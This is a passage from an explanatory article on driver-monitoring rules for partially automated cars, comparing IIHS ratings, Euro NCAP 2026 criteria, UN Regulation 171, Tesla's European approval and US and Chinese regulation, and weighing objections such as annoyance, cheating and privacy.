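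Over the month of the Tesla trial, drivers learned to answer the first reminder sooner, so escalated warnings became rarer. A manufacturer could easily mistake that decline for growing attentiveness. Quartz adds that the longer people used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert ended.

Averages also hide large differences between drivers. In the Volvo trial around Boston, drivers either often ate, groomed or handled electronics while using Pilot Assist or hardly ever did, according to Electronics360. In the Tesla trial, one driver accounted for most of the lockouts. Such differences are a good reason to lock out repeat offenders. Suppose 90% of drivers are inattentive 2% of the time and the other 10% are inattentive 40% of the time. Locking out the second group would lower the average among drivers using the system from 5.8% to 2%.

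That example assumes that the monitor can identify the worst drivers. It also leaves out the possibility that a driver who reads messages with lane centring on will keep reading them with it off.

### What IIHS and Euro NCAP reward

Consumer ratings can push manufacturers to go beyond the legal minimum. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) rates 14 systems on how well they guard against misuse. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The ratings cover models from 2021 to 2024, and the two Tesla versions predate the December 2023 recall.

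To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visible and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. Its lane centring must not discourage the driver from steering, and the driver must confirm any lane change they did not initiate. The automation must not work above 80 mph or while emergency braking is switched off.

No system received a good score for driver monitoring. Ford's two systems on the Mustang Mach-E were the only ones rated acceptable, while four others were marginal and eight were poor. One of the Ford systems, BlueCruise, classified both drivers as attentive in the seconds before the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The ratings compare design features, so a system can score higher than its competitors and still fail to detect a distracted driver.

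Euro NCAP began awarding up to 25 points for driver monitoring in 2026. It had previously awarded two points for drowsiness and distraction warnings, according to Auto Express. Euro NCAP requires the monitor to be on at the start of every journey, and drivers must not be able to adjust its sensitivity or switch it off with a single brief push of a button.

The thresholds are mostly stricter than the original ones in Regulation 171.

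| Behaviour | UN Regulation 171 (2024) | Euro NCAP (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning within 5 seconds | Distracted after 3 to 4 seconds, with an immediate warning |
| Repeated short looks away | The manufacturer needs a strategy, but there is no set limit | Distracted after a total of 10 seconds within 30, or under an accepted alternative |
| Looking back at the road | Long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 seconds | Long enough to interpret the road situation fully |
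| Closed eyes | The manufacturer needs a strategy, for example one that detects drowsiness | Microsleep at 1 to 2 seconds, sleep at 3, unresponsive at 6 |

The rule on repeated glances could have made a difference in San Antonio. Ford's system warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for five seconds. He had therefore looked away for ten seconds within a 26-second period, so he would have counted as distracted under Euro NCAP's definition eight seconds before impact. Unless he then looked at the road properly for a few seconds, his later brief glances would hardly have changed that.

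Euro NCAP also gives points if the car makes its collision and lane support more sensitive when the driver is distracted. This is useful because it does not depend on the driver responding to a warning. It would probably have helped little in San Antonio, however, given the limits of Ford's emergency braking.

Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately under *Assisted Driving*, which assesses how the car keeps the driver engaged, how well it assists, and what it does in an emergency. A car that offers partial automation must score at least 50% there for driver monitoring and 50% for "driving collaboration" before it can earn any driver-monitoring points in the main safety rating. Euro NCAP says this requirement is meant to prevent over-reliance.

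### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE addresses over-reliance more directly than either ISO standard. It states in the introduction to Regulation 171 that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less over time. Manufacturers must have strategies to avoid over-reliance and keep drivers aware of the current mode, and must take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The introduction extends this last aim to "abuse", which ISO 21448 excludes.

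Several requirements deal with problems that crash investigators had found:

- The system must be off each time the driver starts the car, and it may become active only if it can monitor the driver.
- It must not let the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit, as Ford's did.
- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons. The clause sets no minimum force to prevent accidental overrides.
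- If the driver's lack of engagement has led to more than one controlled stop, the driver must not be able to reactivate the system until the next time the car starts.

Manufacturers must also provide free, plain-language information about the system's limits, modes, warnings and handling of privacy. They must not mislead buyers about what the system can do. UNECE accepts that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information.

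The rule on blocked cameras is fairly lenient. If the car temporarily cannot detect where the driver is looking, the system may keep running as long as it does not take the car out of its lane. For a driver in dark sunglasses, the hand sensor might then be the only monitoring left.

A separate regulation covers distraction in cars generally. According to UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), it sets approval requirements for systems that warn of prolonged visual distraction, and all 35 parties present voted for it.

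### Hands-off driving and Tesla's European approval

UNECE has since amended Regulation 171 with the "02 series" of amendments, which lets the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that drivers may have their hands off the wheel for this on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including in towns. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring, and UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records their adoption in June.

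Another proposal would let cars approved under the previous series drop the hands-on-wheel prompt on "highway-like" roads, at speeds up to 130 km/h. UNECE defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. The proposal was due for a vote in November 2026.

During the negotiations, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the reply was that each phase added new uses and did not aim to correct safety deficiencies. This explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but thought hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 too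 close to automated driving.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, went further in April 2026, when it approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving through an EU exemption for technology that existing rules do not allow. ETSC objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the approval could bring hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres to cities and rural roads. The car tracks the driver's eyes and checks whether the hands are "available" to take the wheel. Repeated inattention leads to warnings and then a temporary lockout.

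Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Dutch drivers also have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. RDW's assessment took 18 months and included 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. But it is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how often the monitor misses an inattentive driver.

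Tesla now calls its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system "Tesla Assisted Driving". By late 2026, seven EU countries allowed it, according to AUTO BILD's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?*. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first.

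### The United States and China

The United States has no such approval process. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in afterwards, as it did with Autopilot. A manufacturer can therefore sell a weak monitor until enough crashes reveal the weakness. But US manufacturers must report certain crashes to a central authority. ETSC argues that Europe is "driving blind" because no EU agency does this work. Regulation 171 does require manufacturers to report serious crashes, but to the approval authorities.

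NHTSA's methods are also being questioned. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while driving, and in September 2026 the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary whether Tesla's camera still works when the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. Popa reports that Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", Tesla's abbreviation for Full Self-Driving. Lane centring may well stop a drowsy driver from drifting off the road, but suggesting more automation when the car detects drowsiness means relying on supervision from a driver who has just shown signs of being unfit to provide it.

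China's mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have such systems. The standard covers basic single-lane and multi-lane systems, as well as systems that follow a navigation route. It also includes rules on user training and data recording, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

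According to Gasgoo, the draft Chinese standard submitted for approval required the car to check continuously for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, and to give graded warnings. If inattention triggered the system's emergency function, or the driver looked away or let go too many times, the car had to block reactivation for a set period (News18a). Under the original Regulation 171, a lockout becomes compulsory only after a second controlled stop. If the final Chinese text kept the draft's lockout rule, it is stricter than Regulation 171 on repeatedly inattentive drivers. *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) also describes the standard as stricter than international regulations.

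### Objections to stricter monitoring

The most common objection is that warnings are annoying. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* lists constant warning noises among buyers' frequent complaints and notes that an overactive system can itself distract the driver. Euro NCAP makes some allowance for this by letting a car suppress distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems when the driver is distracted.

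Annoyance is a weaker objection for partial automation than for emergency braking, which has a proven safety benefit that irritated drivers lose if they switch it off. Researchers have found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so drivers who stop using lane centring lose some comfort rather than a proven safety benefit. In an IIHS article, Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

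Irritated drivers may also try to defeat the monitor. Tesla owners have used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves in front of the camera, according to Popa. One owner who sleeps while the system drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Engineers can make cheating harder by combining hand and gaze sensors and checking that the face moves naturally. Some people will still succeed, but most drivers do not cheat, and they should still have a strong monitor.

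Privacy is harder to reconcile with safety. A cabin camera can reveal who is driving, whether they are tired and what they are holding, and in the Philadelphia case a picture from the monitoring system became evidence. If the car analyses the images itself and deletes them at once, the driver has more privacy, but the manufacturer cannot find out what its monitor missed. A reasonable compromise would be to send the manufacturer only summary figures, such as warnings per hour, and to save images only around a crash. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to tell drivers how the system manages privacy, but that clause does not prescribe a method.

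The most fundamental objection is that people cannot reliably supervise good automation, however well the car monitors them. ETSC says monitoring can reduce the decline in attention but not eliminate it. The available evidence supports this, especially crashes in which the driver was looking ahead. But it doesn't establish that partial automation is too dangerous to allow, because crash statistics have not shown a clear increase in risk.

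The objection is strongest in towns. In the Leeds simulator, drivers had only two to four seconds to respond once an urban hazard became dangerous. If a rule allows five seconds before the first warning, a driver could look down, miss the whole event and hit a pedestrian before the monitor has to issue a warning.
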